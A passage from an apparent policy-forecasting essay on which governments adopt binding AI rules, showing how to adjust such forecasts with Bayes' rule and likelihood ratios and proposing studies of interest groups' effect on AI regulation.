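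About a quarter of the 101 documents from the twenty middle powers govern a single sector, and financial supervisors wrote several of the most forceful. A bank takes its supervisor's guidance seriously because it deals with the supervisor constantly, and the supervisor can issue guidance without waiting for a legislature. But the supervisor has no authority over the company that built the bank's AI model. Of the 144 public bodies in the mapping, 31 were new bodies for AI. Only four of those 31 have enforcement powers, and one of the four exists only in a Kenyan bill. Regulators' existing powers should therefore predict quick rules better for companies that use AI than for developers.

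The presence of AI firms has no consistent effect on whether governments adopt binding AI rules. The United States and China have the leading developers, but China was the first country to have a national rule in force and the United States still has none. None of the twenty middle powers has a frontier developer, and half of them have binding provisions. In the American states, Denford and colleagues found that bills tended not to pass where the business environment was weak, perhaps because legislators had few experts to consult. Bills also tended to stall in rich Democratic states, and the researchers speculate that powerful technology companies were resisting them. Local firms may bring both expertise and opposition, so a forecaster needs to know their positions on regulation as well as their locations.

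### How to use a weak predictor

A predictor too weak to rank governments can still justify a small adjustment to a forecast. Bayes' rule gives the size of that adjustment. The forecaster converts the starting probability to odds and multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event happens divided by the probability of seeing it if the event doesn't.

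Suppose 30 per cent of similar governments have passed a binding AI rule within two years. The forecaster then learns that the government in question had an institutional break within the past few decades. If 60 per cent of governments that pass such a rule had a recent break, compared with 40 per cent of those that do not, the likelihood ratio is 60/40, or 1.5.

| Step | Recent break | No recent break |
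|---|---|---|
| Starting odds (30 per cent) | 0.30/0.70 = 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Likelihood ratio | 60/40 = 1.5 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| New odds | 0.64 | 0.29 |
| New probability | 39 per cent | 22 per cent |

The 60 and 40 per cent are assumptions, but it would be unwise to replace them with raw counts from only seven governments. All three governments with a binding rule are among the four youngest, as is one of the four without one. Those counts give a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise 30 per cent to 63 per cent. Counting Biden's order as a binding rule reduces the ratio to 2.25. The case histories also seldom show old coalitions causing the delays. A ratio near 1.5 is a judgement that allows for the small sample and this lack of evidence, and someone who gives more weight to the lack of evidence could reasonably choose 1.

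Forecasters should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If they multiply by 1.5 for a government's recent break and by 1.5 again for its small number of old professional associations, the forecast rises to 49 per cent. But Olson expects a recent break to matter because it leaves fewer such associations, so once forecasters have counted the associations, the break should add little.

### What would justify a larger update

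Raising a forecast from 30 to 60 per cent requires a likelihood ratio of 3.5. An accurate ranking published in advance could help justify a ratio that large. A researcher could fix the date of each country's last break now, count its organised groups, and predict the order in which governments will correct AI rules they have admitted are defective. If the true correlation were a modest 0.43, a result of that size would be significant only with at least about 22 governments and few ties.

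Comparing professions within one country would take less work and would hold the constitution constant. In Germany, for example, a researcher could measure how long it takes to change AI rules that affect tax consultants, doctors and machinery makers, which all have old associations, and compare that with rules for newer occupations that have none. If the first group of rules consistently took twice as long to change, and the difference remained after allowing for how technical the rules were, neither veto players nor national wealth could explain it.

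We could justify a larger update about a particular rule if documents showed that officials moved towards an old association's request, with no other reason for the change. Researchers could also test the theory across American states by adding the number of registered lobbying organisations to the existing data on AI bills. If states with more organisations took no longer to pass or amend AI laws, after controlling for party and wealth, the likelihood ratio should move back towards 1.
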